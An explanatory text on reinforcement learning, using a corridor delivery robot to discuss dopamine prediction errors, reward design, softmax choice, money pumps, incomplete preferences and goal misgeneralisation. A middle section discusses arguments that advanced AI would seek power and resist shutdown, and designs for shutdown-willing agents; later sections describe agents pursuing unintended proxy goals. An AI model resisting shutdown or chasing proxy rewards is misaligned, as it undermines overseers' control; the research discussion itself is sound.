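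Animal experiments partly inspired temporal-difference learning. In one, a rat learns that food follows a light. The experimenters then play a tone with the light, and food still follows. The rat learns nothing about the tone, apparently because it already expects food after the light, so there is no prediction error to learn from.

Schultz and colleagues connected the theory to dopamine neurons, which lie deep in the brain and use dopamine to signal to other regions. They recorded single neurons in awake monkeys. In one task, a monkey received a drop of fruit juice if it touched a lever after a small light came on.

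Early in training, most of these neurons fired briefly just after the juice arrived. After several days, they fired when the light came on and no longer responded to the juice. If the monkey made a mistake and got no juice, their firing fell below its normal rate when the juice would have come, more than a second after the light. An expected reward had failed to arrive and nothing else had happened, so the neurons could not simply have been responding to rewards.

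The temporal-difference error behaves the same way. Once the robot's estimates have settled, its error on delivery is 0. If the delivery earns nothing, the error is −1, and if the robot receives a parcel in cell 3 when it had been expecting no more reward, the error is +0.9. Schultz and colleagues trained a temporal-difference model on a cue followed by a reward, and its error moved from the reward to the cue, as the neurons' activity had. To get the timing right, they had to give the model a separate adjustable weight for every moment after the cue. They acknowledged that almost nothing was known about how a brain tracks such intervals.

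They also saw limits to what the signal could teach. The neurons responded in much the same way to apple and to juice, and mostly didn't respond to unpleasant events such as a puff of air on the hand. An animal that learned only from this signal might approach food when it was thirsty, because the signal doesn't identify the kind of reward.

These recordings showed a correlation, but later experiments tested causation by switching the neurons on and off with light, a technique called optogenetics. *Striatal dopamine signals reflect perceived cue–action–outcome associations in mice* (2024) cites such experiments, and many more recordings, as support for the prediction-error account. Dudhabhate and Costa (2026), in *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors*, call the account one of the most influential ideas in neuroscience, "although not without controversy".

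Part of the controversy is about what the errors concern. *Dopamine transients do not act as model-free prediction errors during associative learning* (2020) reports three experiments in which researchers activated rats' dopamine neurons while the rats were learning which events went together. The preceding cues did not gain value, as they should have if dopamine delivers a model-free error. The rats instead learned what followed each cue, which is closer to building a model. In *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains*, Costa, Shimbo and colleagues (2025) measured dopamine release while rats learned to predict neutral cues and, separately, rewards. The release tracked errors in both kinds of prediction.

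The signal may also differ between regions. *Dopamine encodes deep network teaching signals for individual learning trajectories* (2025) finds that dopamine in one part of the striatum, a region involved in choosing actions, fits a partial prediction error, which is the reward minus what the current stimulus predicts, leaving out the animal's other grounds for expecting a reward. All these results still involve a prediction error, but they revise the account of what the brain predicts or which information it uses.

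Experiments on timing pose a more basic challenge. In *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning*, Burke, Taylor and colleagues (2026) played thirsty mice a short tone followed by sugar water. One group waited 60 seconds between trials and had 50 trials a day, while the other waited 600 seconds and had six. The first group took an average of 94 trials to start licking at the tone in anticipation, and the second took 8.8. Both needed about the same total training time, so the extra trials made almost no difference. Dopamine responses to the tone appeared after 36 trials in the first group and 3.6 in the second. Waits of 30 and 300 seconds also gave about a tenfold difference in the number of trials needed to learn.

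A modeller could reproduce this by raising α when rewards are further apart, but standard temporal-difference learning gives no reason to do so. *Learning depends on the information conveyed by temporal relationships between events* (2024) makes a related criticism of models that learn trial by trial. These models predict a hidden "associative strength" rather than behaviour, so they can predict which of two animals will respond more but not by how much.

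Burke and colleagues favour a model in which animals learn backwards, by checking what came before a reward when it arrives. *Reward Prediction-Error Fidelity* (2026) explains that in this model the memory of earlier events lasts longer when rewards are further apart, and dopamine signals a likely cause instead of a prediction error. Forward and backward learning give different results when a cue is unreliable. If a tone comes before every reward but only one tone in ten brings a reward, the forward prediction is 10 per cent and the backward association is 100 per cent.

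Jeong, Zsembik and colleagues (2026), in *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning*, tested this by training mice with two tones, A and B, each followed by sugar water half the time. One group then heard only tone A, now without rewards, while another group also heard tone B with its usual rewards. Both groups stopped licking at tone A. After a period with no rewards for either tone, the researchers again rewarded both tones half the time. The first group relearned tone A within a few trials. The second took about as long as it had originally, and 40 per cent of those mice never relearned it. On the backward account, rewards that arrived without tone A had erased the association. When the researchers suppressed dopamine at those rewards, the mice relearned quickly.

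The difference between the first two groups could also be explained by a model based on prediction errors in which animals infer that they are in a new hidden context. Jeong and colleagues therefore gave a third group the unrewarded tone A for five days and the rewarded tone B only on later days. The hidden-context model predicts that these mice would relearn tone A quickly, because they had the same extinction training as the first group. They relearned it slowly, which is good evidence against that family of models. But the paper is a preprint, and its senior author, Vijay Namboodiri, is also the senior author of the paper by Burke and colleagues and runs the laboratory that developed the backward model.

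Engineers can use temporal-difference learning whether or not brains do, but the dispute weakens the claim that brains run this particular algorithm. Haas allows that reinforcement learning could be a useful framework for studying the mind even if the brain doesn't implement it directly.

### What prediction cannot supply

Temporal-difference learning passes value back from a reward to the steps that lead to it, but the reward itself, r in the update rule, has to be supplied from outside. If every reward is 0 and the estimates start at 0, every error is 0 and the robot never learns to prefer anything. If the designer gives −1 for a delivery instead of 1, the same algorithm produces estimates of −0.875 and −0.45 after three trips, and the robot learns to avoid cell 5.

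On the prediction-error account, brains also need access to a measure of reward. Schultz and colleagues list this first among the things a neural system would need to compute the error.

A cue can become rewarding in a limited sense. Schultz and colleagues note that an arbitrary signal works as a reward once an animal has learned to associate it with one. Similarly, the robot learns to step right from cell 3 because of the value it has learned for cell 4. But that value depends on the reward it predicts, so when deliveries stop earning points, the estimate for cell 4 halves on every trip.

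Accurate forecasts therefore can't correct a badly written reward, like the earlier one for entering cell 5, and a bonus that is harmless in one task can make the robot fail at another. Leaving the battery aside, suppose the designer adds half a point to every step to encourage the robot to keep moving. If the robot keeps making new trips forever, the bonus adds 5 to the value of every state at γ = 0.9 and changes none of its choices. But if the task ends with the delivery, delivering from cell 4 is worth 1.5 and wandering up and down forever is worth 5, so a robot that predicts its rewards correctly will wander and never deliver the parcel.

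### How forecasts go wrong

Forecasts can also be wrong when the standard is right. The simplest cause is that the agent has no experience of a state. After the three trips from cell 3, the estimates for cells 1 and 2 are still at their starting value of 0. If a second delivery point worth 5 points opened in cell 1, the robot would keep going right, because it expects no points on the left and one on the right. Its behaviour would look like a firm preference for cell 5.

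When an agent has too many states to store a value for each in a table, it uses a neural network, which estimates the value of a new state from similar ones. This lets the agent act in places it has never been, but the estimate can be wrong when two states look alike and differ in value. A robot that relies on its camera might drive towards a stairwell because the stairwell looks like more corridor.

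Another failure comes from choosing the highest of several uncertain estimates. In Q-learning, a common method, the agent updates its estimate of an action's value using the highest estimated action value in the next state. Some of those estimates are too high by chance, and the highest is especially likely to be one of them.

Suppose a lobby with ten doors opens off cell 2. Behind each door the robot gains or loses 1 point with equal probability, so every door is really worth 0. If the robot tries each door once, it has a 1,023 in 1,024 chance of recording at least one gain. From cell 2, the lobby then almost always looks worth 0.9, while delivering the parcel is worth 0.81, so the robot turns into the lobby. An agent that overestimates like this tends to choose places with many unpredictable options it has hardly tried, and the results are on average worse than it expected. More tries gradually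 correct the error. Engineers can also have the agent learn two sets of estimates from separate experience, using one to pick the best action and the other to score it.

A discount that is too steep distorts behaviour even when the agent has plenty of experience. In the earlier dilemma, the robot is in cell 3 with 5 units of charge. If each delivery earns a point, however late it is, going right earns one point in two steps and nothing afterwards. If the robot recharges first, it delivers four steps after recharging and can then make another delivery every eight steps.

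| Discount factor | Deliver now and run out of charge | Recharge first and keep delivering |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.39 |
| 0.9 | 0.90 | 1.04 |

The switch comes at a discount factor of about 0.887. Below that, the robot gives up all its later deliveries to make one delivery sooner. A robot with a discount factor of 0.9 would also strand itself if it earned a point only for the first delivery of the day, so a stranded robot isn't necessarily discounting too steeply.

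## Choosing among competing actions

A robot with a forecast for every action still has to pick one. The simplest rule, greedy selection, is to take the action with the highest predicted value. *Model-Free RL or Action Sequences?* describes reinforcement learning in roughly these terms. The rule works well when the forecasts are accurate, but a greedy robot that underrates an action may never find out, because it doesn't try that action. The robot that had only delivered to cell 5 would never discover the better delivery point in cell 1.

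### Leaving some choices to chance

Agents therefore often choose partly at random. Cos and colleagues' agent picked a behaviour at random a fifth of the time, but exploring like this is as likely to lead to a disastrous action as to a slightly inferior one. The softmax rule instead ties the probability of each action to its predicted value:

π(a) = exp(Q(a)/τ) / Σ_b exp(Q(b)/τ)

Here π(a) is the probability of choosing action a, Q(a) is its predicted value, and exp(x) means e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. The sum covers every available action b, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. The temperature, τ (tau), sets how random the choice is. With only two actions, the rule becomes

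π(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(Q(A) − Q(B))/τ))

so only the difference between the two values matters. *A view-based decision mechanism for rewards in the primate amygdala* uses this form to model how monkeys choose between two objects.

Suppose one action is worth 0.9 and the other 0.7:

| Temperature | Chance of picking the better action |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | 98% |
| 0.1 | 88% |
| 1 | 55% |
| 10 | 50.5% |

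A low temperature makes the robot almost always choose the action with the highest value, and a high one makes it choose almost at random. If a third action were worth −1, a robot with a temperature of 0.1 would try it about once in 200 million choices, while one using Cos and colleagues' method would try it about once in 15.

The right temperature depends on the scale of the rewards. Multiplying every reward by ten raises a softmax robot's chance of stepping the right way from 88 per cent to near certainty, even though both scales express the same preferences in decision theory. At 88 per cent, the robot gets from cell 1 to cell 5 without a wrong turn on only 60 per cent of its trips. Engineers often start with a high temperature and lower it as the forecasts improve.

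### Wavering between goals

Both rules assume that each action has a single predicted value. A designer could instead give each goal a strength and have the robot serve the stronger goal at every step. Suppose the strength of delivery is always 3.5 and the strength of charging equals the charge deficit, the number of units below 10. The robot leaves the charger with 9 units. In cell 3 it has 7 units left and a deficit of 3, so it continues. In cell 4 it has 6 units left and a deficit of 4, so it turns back one step short of delivery. If its battery has aged and never holds more than 9 units, the robot will turn back on every trip and never deliver anything.

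A slow charger makes the wavering worse. If the charger adds one unit at a time, the robot leaves as soon as it has 7 units, because its deficit is then only 3. One step later it has 6 units and turns back. It will go back and forth between cells 1 and 2 until someone intervenes.

The pulls measure only how much the robot needs something, not what its next step would achieve. In cell 4, the robot is one step from the delivery and three from the charger, but neither pull reflects these distances. Muraven recommends an account of motivation in which a goal's pull also depends on how likely the agent is to succeed and how soon. On that account, the pull of delivery would grow as the robot approached cell 5.

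Muraven also proposes that an agent should select one goal and suppress the others for a while, as people do. Experiments suggest that people are less likely to remember goals they have set aside. The designer could imitate this by adding 1 to the pull of whichever goal the robot is already pursuing. In cell 4, delivery would then win by 4.5 to 4. But a bonus of 3 would be too large. A robot in cell 4 with only 4 units of charge left would still choose delivery, by 6.5 to 6, and would run out in cell 2 on the way home.

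Comparing whole plans removes the fault without a bonus. Suppose the robot is in cell 4 with 6 units. Delivering first takes five steps, one to cell 5 and four to the charger. Charging first takes seven steps, three to the charger and four to cell 5. Delivering first is quicker, and the robot reaches the charger with one unit left. With 4 units, the comparison favors charging first, because a robot that delivered first would never reach the charger.

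Planning also helps an agent find actions that serve several goals. Muraven's example is studying in a group, which helps people learn and gives them company. If new parcels arrive in cell 1, the robot can collect one whenever it charges. Plans still have to change when circumstances do, as when someone building a shed runs out of nails, finds the shop closed and paints the trim instead. Muraven thinks conflict between goals is useful because it stops any one of them from taking over. That is a reason to give an agent several goals, but the agent doesn't have to waver between them.

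### Paying to go round in a circle

To compare plans, an agent must rank their outcomes, and the ranking can be circular, as it was for the three flats. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, imagines an academic who is offered a full professorship but prefers an assistant professorship because it pays more. He also prefers an associate professorship to the assistant one, and the full one to the associate, because each step up brings more prestige for slightly less pay. A dean charges him $20 for each switch, so after three switches he has his original offer and $60 less.

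The parcel-swapping robot described earlier gave something up only once per round, but a robot can also do so on every swap. Suppose it prefers parcel A to B, B to C, and C to A, and will give up one unit of charge for each swap. It swaps A for C, C for B, and B for A, and ends up with the parcel it started with and three fewer units of charge.

A robot that looks ahead can escape this version. If it knows there will be exactly three offers, it can work backwards. It would accept the third, so accepting the second would leave it with A and three units fewer. Refusing the second would leave it with C, which it prefers to A, and only one unit fewer. It therefore accepts the first offer and refuses the second, which is a fair trade of one unit for a parcel it prefers.

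Gustafsson therefore describes a pump that works on agents with foresight. The robot holds A and knows that a trader will make up to three offers, stopping as soon as it accepts one:

1. Pay one unit and keep A.
2. Swap A for B.
3. Swap A for C.

The robot would accept the third offer, because it prefers C to A. Refusing the second offer would therefore leave it with C, and it prefers B to C, so it would accept the second. Refusing the first would then leave it with B. The robot prefers A to B by enough to pay a unit, so it accepts the first offer. It has paid to keep a parcel it could have kept for free by refusing all three offers. Here foresight causes the loss, because the robot correctly predicts what its circular preferences would lead it to do.

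A trader is unlikely to come to the corridor with these offers. Gustafsson considers that irrelevant, because whether someone's preferences are rational shouldn't depend on which situations they meet. An engineer may reasonably care how often the loss would occur. But circular preferences cause trouble even without a trader, because a robot that has them has no best option when it chooses among all three parcels.

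### Whether a capable agent must maximise a utility

Coherence arguments extend this reasoning from circular preferences to every departure from maximising expected utility. As AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* summarises them, an agent can be manipulated into giving up things it values for no gain unless its preferences amount to maximising expected utility. If advanced AI systems avoid such losses, they should all act as if they maximised some utility function. Writers on AI safety have often added that such systems would probably seek power and resist being shut down.

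*There are no coherence theorems* objects that no theorem establishes the first step. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem identifies which preferences a utility function can represent, but does not address exploitation. The complete class theorem does concern avoidable losses, but it assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive. Money pumps show how agents can lose, but only under further assumptions about how they choose. The objection focuses on completeness because Gustafsson's money pumps for the other three axioms all assume it.

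An agent with incomplete preferences has a "preferential gap" between some options, meaning that it neither prefers one nor is indifferent between them. A small bonus can distinguish a gap from indifference. Someone who is indifferent between two pots of ten dollars will prefer whichever pot gets an extra dollar. Someone who can't choose between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album may still be unable to choose when the egg comes with a dollar. Eventually picking one doesn't mean they prefer it, because they could pick arbitrarily.

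Suppose the robot has a gap between parcels A and B that a unit or two of charge can't close. It holds A and can swap it for B, then swap B for A minus one unit of charge. It has no objection to either swap, but if it makes both, it has lost a unit. This is weaker than the pump for circular preferences, because nothing in the robot's preferences requires it to accept either offer. Gustafsson therefore constructs a stronger one, again with a trader who stops at the first acceptance:

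1. Pay one unit and keep A.
2. Pay two units and keep A.
3. Swap A for B.
4. Swap A for B and pay one unit.

At the fourth offer, the robot might accept or refuse. Refusing the third offer therefore risks getting B at a cost of one unit, with no chance of anything the robot prefers to B. A cautious robot would accept the third offer and get B free. At the second offer, it would then be choosing between A minus two units and B, and could choose either. Refusing the first offer therefore risks leaving it with A minus two units, with no chance of anything it prefers to A minus one unit. So it accepts the first offer and pays one unit, although it could have kept A by refusing every offer.

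*There are no coherence theorems* proposes a simple defence, which is never to choose anything worse than an option one has already turned down. A robot that follows this rule won't accept the fourth offer after refusing the third, or the second after refusing the first. It therefore no longer has to pay at the start to protect itself, and can refuse the first offer and end up with A or B. If its strict preferences are transitive and it can foresee the offers, the rule never requires it to choose something it likes less.

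Gustafsson excludes this defence by assuming that only the options still available should matter to a choice, so the robot should ignore any option it has refused. The assumption has some appeal as a principle of rationality for people, but it is a poor basis for predicting what machines will do. An engineer can build the defence in as a rule, and an agent that follows it avoids losses. The rule requires memory, because a robot whose state records only its current parcel and charge has no record of whether it once refused something better. The designer therefore has to add past refusals to the state, as with the side the robot chose at the first doorway.

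Petersen proved a more general result in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023). Under Petersen's rule, an agent chooses among the plans that are acceptable now, excluding any that was strictly worse than another of them at an earlier point. Agents that follow this rule avoid sure losses and don't pass up sure gains, even under uncertainty. The result matters for safety because Elliott Thornley has proposed using preferential gaps to design agents that willingly shut down when someone presses a button. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) also argues for dropping completeness, using the example of customer-service agents that can decide on refunds.

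However, avoiding losses may not be enough. John Wentworth and David Lorell argue in *Why Not Subagents* that an agent with gaps can do better by agreeing in advance to close some of them. They imagine themselves sharing pizzas, where either can veto a change of topping. John prefers pepperoni to mushroom and mushroom to anchovy. David prefers anchovy to pepperoni and pepperoni to mushroom. John would veto any change to anchovy and David would veto any change from it, so the pair has a gap between anchovy and each of the other two toppings.

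Suppose John and David could swap mushroom for anchovy on 40 evenings and anchovy for pepperoni on 20 others. If John allows half of his 40 swaps and David allows all 20 of his, they have anchovy as often as before and pepperoni instead of mushroom on 20 evenings, which both prefer. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that agents whose preferences have this kind of gap have a reason to commit to more complete preferences, and that the process stops only when they maximise a utility function. They acknowledge as weak points that John and David must agree about which offers are likely, and that the two ignore the future when they trade but not when they sign the contract.

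An agent that compares whole plans could make the same gain without changing its preferences, because it would see that a plan with the extra swaps is better for both parties and choose it. But if it has to follow a plan and remember what it refused, it may in practice start to behave as if its preferences were complete, which is known as the trammelling problem. Petersen replies with the example of a hungry and thirsty mule that can't compare hay with water. Once it starts walking towards the hay, its destination is predictable, but it could just as well have chosen the water. When the mule knows its options from the start, its later behaviour follows from an arbitrary first choice and doesn't show that it prefers hay. When new options turn up unexpectedly, some gaps in its preferences may close, but Petersen proved a limit on how many.

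A commenter on *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* objected that this only moves the trammelling to the start, when the agent picks its plan. Thornley's purpose depends on which plans the agent considers acceptable before it picks one. If it could as easily pick a plan in which it shuts down as one in which it doesn't, the gap remains, but an operator who needs it to shut down can't rely on an arbitrary choice. The gap is useful only if the agent also has no reason to interfere with the shutdown button, and Petersen's theorems don't establish that.

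Money pumps give a designer a good reason to remove circular preferences, but a much weaker reason to fill every gap in an agent's preferences. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) adds that maximising expected utility exactly is computationally intractable, so an agent with limited resources may do better not to attempt it.

### Learning to act without stored values

Every method so far has relied on forecasts or rankings. A robot can also learn which way to step without storing either. In policy-gradient learning, the agent adjusts its policy directly, making actions more likely when good results follow them. The basic result is

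∇J = E[Q(s, a) ∇log π(a | s)]

Its parts read as follows:

- J: the expected discounted total of reward, which the agent is trying to increase
- ∇: the direction in which to change the policy's adjustable numbers for the fastest increase
- E: the average over the states and actions that the agent meets under its current policy
- Q(s, a): the value of action a in state s
- log π(a | s): the natural logarithm of the probability of choosing a in s

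The agent doesn't need to know Q. In REINFORCE, the best-known version, it finishes a trip and then uses the discounted total of the rewards that followed each action in place of Q.

Suppose the robot sets off from cell 3 with plenty of charge, and only its first step is undecided. It always goes right afterwards. Its policy has one adjustable number, θ (theta), and it steps right with probability p = 1/(1 + exp(−θ)). At first θ is 0, so p is 50 per cent. With a learning rate of 1, the updates are:

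- after a step right: θ rises by R × (1 − p)
- after a step left: θ falls by R × p

R is the total that followed, which is again 0.9 if the robot went right and 0.729 if it went left. Going right raises θ by 0.45, which makes the robot 61 per cent likely to go right next time. Going left lowers θ by about 0.36, which makes it 41 per cent likely to go right. A left turn makes another left turn more likely because the robot still delivered the parcel. But the rise is bigger than the fall, so over many trips the robot learns to go right.

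A stored value can reduce the noise in this learning. If the robot subtracts the average total, 0.8145, before each update, the result is +0.0855 after a step right and −0.0855 after a step left. Either way, θ now rises by about 0.043, so every trip improves the policy. In an actor-critic method, the critic supplies this stored value.

Bennett, Niv and Langdon (2021), in *Value-free reinforcement learning*, argue that policy gradients may explain how animals learn. Most models in neuroscience assume that animals compare learned values, but Bennett and colleagues review findings on behaviour and the brain that they think policy-gradient models explain more simply. A later experiment, reported in *Mesolimbic dopamine adapts the rate of learning from action*, supports them. It compared two models of how nine mice learned to collect a reward that followed a cue after a delay. The models had the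 same number of adjustable parameters, but one learned values and the other used a form of REINFORCE. The REINFORCE model fitted the data significantly better, though a different value-learning model might have done better than the one tested.

In *Is there Value in Reinforcement Learning?*, Fox and Loewenstein (2025) reply that policy gradients don't get rid of value. The agent doesn't need value to act, but it does to learn, because its updates use R, which estimates the action's value from a single trip. Immediate reward can't replace R. In the example, the first step earns 0 in either direction, so a robot that learned only from immediate reward would never change θ. Fox and Loewenstein call the estimate "volatile" because the agent discards it after each update. Value-based agents instead store values and work out a policy from them whenever they act.

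They also explain that the issue is easy to miss because many experiments use tasks like choosing between slot machines, where an action doesn't affect what happens next. The expected reward and the value are then the same number, so these experiments can't show which one the learner uses. Policy-gradient models have fewer parameters to fit, but the agent has to remember its whole trip, as a Monte Carlo learner does.

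Fox and Loewenstein instead ask whether animals maximise a discounted sum of rewards at all. If they don't, value in the usual sense may not exist, but a policy-gradient method can still work as long as the agent can judge how well a whole trip went. For example, no reward that ignored the robot's first choice could express the task of keeping to the same side at both doorways, but the robot could learn to keep left at both from a single score for the whole trip.

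If engineers freeze the robot's policy after training, the robot keeps only the policy's parameters, θ. It goes right because going right led to more reward during training, and it no longer has a standard for judging new outcomes.

### Recovering values from choice probabilities

Under one assumption, a policy still contains some information about value. Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning rewards an agent for keeping its choices varied as well as for getting good results. The bonus is τ times the entropy, a measure of how unpredictable the choice is. The best policy for this combined objective is the softmax rule, with the same τ as its temperature. Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou use this to motivate their search for value signals in language models in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models* (2026). Taking logarithms of the softmax rule gives

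log π(a | s) = (Q(s, a) − V(s)) / τ

where V(s), the soft value of the state, is τ times the logarithm of the sum in the rule. Subtracting the equation for one action from the equation for another removes V(s):

Q(s, a) − Q(s, b) = τ × [log π(a | s) − log π(b | s)]

If an agent picks the better of two actions 88 per cent of the time, the log-probabilities of the actions differ by about 2. This implies a difference in value of 0.2 at a temperature of 0.1, but of 2 at a temperature of 1, so an observer has to know the temperature to infer the difference in value from the agent's choices.

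The probabilities don't reveal the absolute values. At a temperature of 0.1, an agent would choose between actions worth 0.9 and 0.7 with the same probabilities as between actions worth −5.0 and −5.2, although V(s) is about 0.913 in the first case and −4.987 in the second. An observer who sees only the agent's choices can't tell whether it is choosing between two good outcomes or two terrible ones.

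This reading also holds only if the agent has reached the best policy for this objective. Xu and colleagues describe the setting as idealised and offer the equation as motivation rather than proof. The reading fails for the robot that learned by REINFORCE. After one trip to the left, the robot steps right 41 per cent of the time. At a temperature of 0.1, this would imply that left is better by about 0.036, when it is worse by 0.171. Further training wouldn't make the reading accurate, because REINFORCE without an entropy bonus keeps pushing the probability of going right towards 100 per cent, so the implied difference grows without limit.

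The equation also cannot show that an agent has values, because any policy that gives every action a nonzero probability, even one made up by rolling dice, is exactly optimal for some reward. One such reward is τ log π(a | s) for each action, which makes the soft value of every state 0.

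## Testing what an agent values

Almost any policy is optimal for some reward, so a record of an agent's choices can't establish what it values. A tester has to change something, such as the worth of the outcome the agent seems to be working for, and see whether the choices change too.

### Making the outcome worthless

The psychologists Anthony Dickinson and Bernard Balleine used this method, called outcome devaluation, to find out whether rats press a lever because of the food it brings. A rat first learns to press the lever for a particular food. The experimenters then take the lever away and put the rat off the food by letting it eat its fill or by making it ill after eating the food. When they return the lever, pressing it no longer brings food, so the rat can't learn to stop by tasting the food again. If it presses less from the start, it must be combining two facts it learned separately,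 that pressing brings this food and that this food is no longer worth having. Rats usually press less after moderate training, but after long training they often press as much as before, apparently out of habit.

The same test works on the corridor robot, again leaving the battery aside:

1. Let the robot deliver parcels until its estimates settle, at 1 for cell 4 and 0.9 for cell 3.
2. Hold it at the delivery point and have it hand over parcels for no points.
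3. Put it in cell 3 with a parcel, and offer it another job to the left with a predicted value of 0.5.
4. Record which way it goes, still giving no points for deliveries.

In step 2, a model-based robot learns that handing over a parcel earns nothing. It recalculates the value of cell 3 as 0 and goes left on its first trip. A model-free robot learns nothing about cells 3 and 4, because it doesn't pass through them. With a learning rate of 0.5 and γ at 0.9, its estimates change only as it makes more trips:

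| Unrewarded trips | Cell 3, model-based | Cell 4, model-free | Cell 3, model-free |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.9 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.675 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.125 | 0.45 |

The model-free estimate for cell 3 again lags one trip behind the estimate for cell 4, so the robot makes three pointless trips before it rates the other job higher. A robot with a frozen policy would keep going right forever.

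A robot that passes is choosing by what the outcome is worth to it now, but it doesn't have to be a planner. The agent described earlier that stores separate forecasts of parcels and strandings could pass without any model of the corridor by setting the worth of a parcel to 0.

Filling the robot's battery and seeing whether it still heads for the charger would be much less informative. The robot's state includes its charge, so it may have learned during training that the charger is worth little when the battery is full, at 15 units. The tester should make the outcome worthless in a way the robot has never encountered, and then let the robot experience that outcome. Balleine and Dickinson found that rats could keep working for food they no longer needed until they had eaten it on a full stomach.

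An agent can also fail the test for more than one reason. In a task described by Molinaro and Collins, people set off for one of two equally distant targets, and a disruption then moved them closer to the other. Most kept going to their original target. Because an agent may persist out of commitment to a plan, the tester should devalue the outcome before the agent sets off. The test also shows only whether the outcome matters to the agent. To find out how much it matters, a tester can make the agent give up more and more to get the outcome until it stops pursuing it, as in the experiments on fairness and helping discussed below.

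### Moving the coin

Devaluation doesn't show which part of an outcome the agent was pursuing. Suppose the robot steers by camera, and the delivery hatch has always been in cell 5. The robot earns a point for each parcel it delivers, so the reward matches what the designer wants. It could have learned to find the hatch or to drive right until the corridor ends. Both strategies earn full points until someone moves the hatch to cell 2, when driving to the end of the corridor stops working.

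If the robot then drives smoothly past the hatch to cell 5, the failure is called goal misgeneralisation. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) defines this as earning low reward in a new environment while still acting capably, as if to maximise some other reward. This differs from the fault in the earlier reward for entering cell 5, where a robot could score highly on the reward its designer wrote by shuttling in and out of the cell. A robot that drives past the hatch scores nothing.

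Their best-known experiment used CoinRun, a video game in which a character dodges enemies and obstacles to reach a coin worth 10 points. In training, the coin was always at the right end of the level. When the experimenters moved it, the agent still handled the obstacles well but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

An agent that ignores the coin can still hit it by accident, so Langosco and colleagues measured how often an agent hit an invisible coin and used that rate as a baseline. Even agents trained only with coins at the end of the level did slightly better than this baseline, so the coin may have influenced them a little. Placing the coin at random in 2 per cent of the training levels greatly reduced the failure. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that scattering the coins over the rightmost fifth of the level was enough for an agent to find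 them anywhere.

Variety doesn't always work so quickly. Langosco and colleagues also trained a simulated mouse to find cheese in the top right corner of a maze. When they varied the cheese's position within a region around the corner, the mouse kept using the corner as a guide until the region was quite large.

In 2023, Alexander Turner and co-authors examined the internals of a maze-solving network of this kind. The mouse went to the cheese in some mazes and to the corner in others, so the network didn't just have one wrong goal in place of the right one. They also found eleven channels, or sets of internal signals, that tracked the position of the cheese, and could partly redirect the mouse by altering them.

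The test for a trained agent is then:

1. List what always went with reward during training, such as a place, a colour or a direction.
2. Build situations in which these separate.
3. Check that the agent still acts competently there.
4. Count which of them it follows, and compare the result with an agent that ignores them all.

The third step matters because an agent that is merely lost also misses the coin. Langosco and colleagues suggest comparing two explanations of the agent's path. One is that an agent produced it while pursuing some goal R, and the other is that it came from a "device", a fixed rule d with no goal:

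p_agent(path) = Σ_R p(path | R) × p(R)

p_device(path) = Σ_d p(path | d) × p(d)

Each sum adds the likelihood of the path under every candidate, weighted by how plausible that candidate was beforehand. In a small grid, the calculation assigned a 99.99 per cent probability of being goal-directed to a policy that went to where the goal used to be, and about 7 per cent to a policy that got stuck when its starting point moved. The calculation becomes impractical in large environments, and the tester still has to decide in advance which goals are plausible.

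*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) uses a simpler check. It scores each trained mouse twice, once for reaching the cheese and once for reaching the corner. Mice that scored badly on the cheese tended to score well on the corner, which suggests that they could still navigate. But this check works only if the tester correctly guesses which wrong goal the mouse has learned.

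The agent may also be following a feature that isn't on the list. In CoinRun, an agent that runs right and an agent that runs towards a tall wall behave the same way until someone tests them on levels where the wall isn't on the right. Passing the test shows that the agent follows the intended feature when the listed alternatives would lead it elsewhere, but doesn't rule out alternatives that aren't listed.

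The wrong goal can also be a means to the right one. In another game, Langosco and colleagues rewarded an agent for opening chests, which used up keys. Chests outnumbered keys two to one in training, so keys were always worth collecting. When they reversed the ratio, the agent went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest. It sometimes chased the pictures of the keys it already had, displayed in a corner of the screen.

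### Preferences among unfamiliar objects

An agent with an unintended goal may still pursue it consistently. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained agents to find a coloured shape in a maze, such as a red cross. Most were then trained again with a second object. After training, Brown and Young gave each agent 276 pairs of objects to choose between, including colours and shapes it had never seen, and ran each pair 100 times.

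Brown and Young assigned each object a score and predicted the agent's choices by applying the softmax rule to the scores, with a temperature of 1. No set of scores could fit an agent that preferred A to B, B to C and C to A. They fitted the scores to three quarters of the pairs, then used them to predict which object the agent would choose more often in each remaining pair. About 90 per cent of these predictions were right. This consistency is surprising because the agents had only trained with one object in the maze, and nothing in their training rewarded consistent choices between two.

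The scores also reflect the agent's earlier training. Agents trained on one goal and then another still partly liked the features of the first, even when the second lacked them. If the two goals shared a feature, agents came to like that feature more and learned to value the new feature less.

Brown and Young explain this with a model in which an object's score is the sum of the values of its features, and training raises the goal's features until their sum reaches a target. Suppose the target is 2, all values start at 0 and every feature is equally easy to learn. An agent trains on red crosses and then on red rings:

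| Feature | After red crosses | After red rings |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 1 | 1.5 |
| Cross | 1 | 1 |
| Ring | 0 | 0.5 |

The red ring started the second round with a score of 1 because it was red, so the scores for "red" and "ring" had to rise by only 1 in total. If the second goal had been a black ring, "ring" would have risen to 1. At the end, the red ring scores 2 and the red cross 2.5, so in this simplified case the agent would choose its old goal, the red cross, over its new one 62 per cent of the time.

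The full model also allows some features to be easier to learn than others. It fitted the choices of 298 agents well using 57 adjustable parameters shared among them. A version fitted only to agents with one round of training could also predict the choices of agents with two. But a version that ignored the order of training did nearly as well, so order accounts for little of the overall variation.

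It is harder to predict which features an agent will favour. Brown and Young's agents usually favoured shape over colour. Langosco and colleagues had found the opposite in their maze, where an agent that had learned to reach a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line 89 per cent of the time. Brown and Young tested one network design in one kind of maze and trained each agent only once, so their result doesn't give a general rule, and a tester has to check the particular agent.

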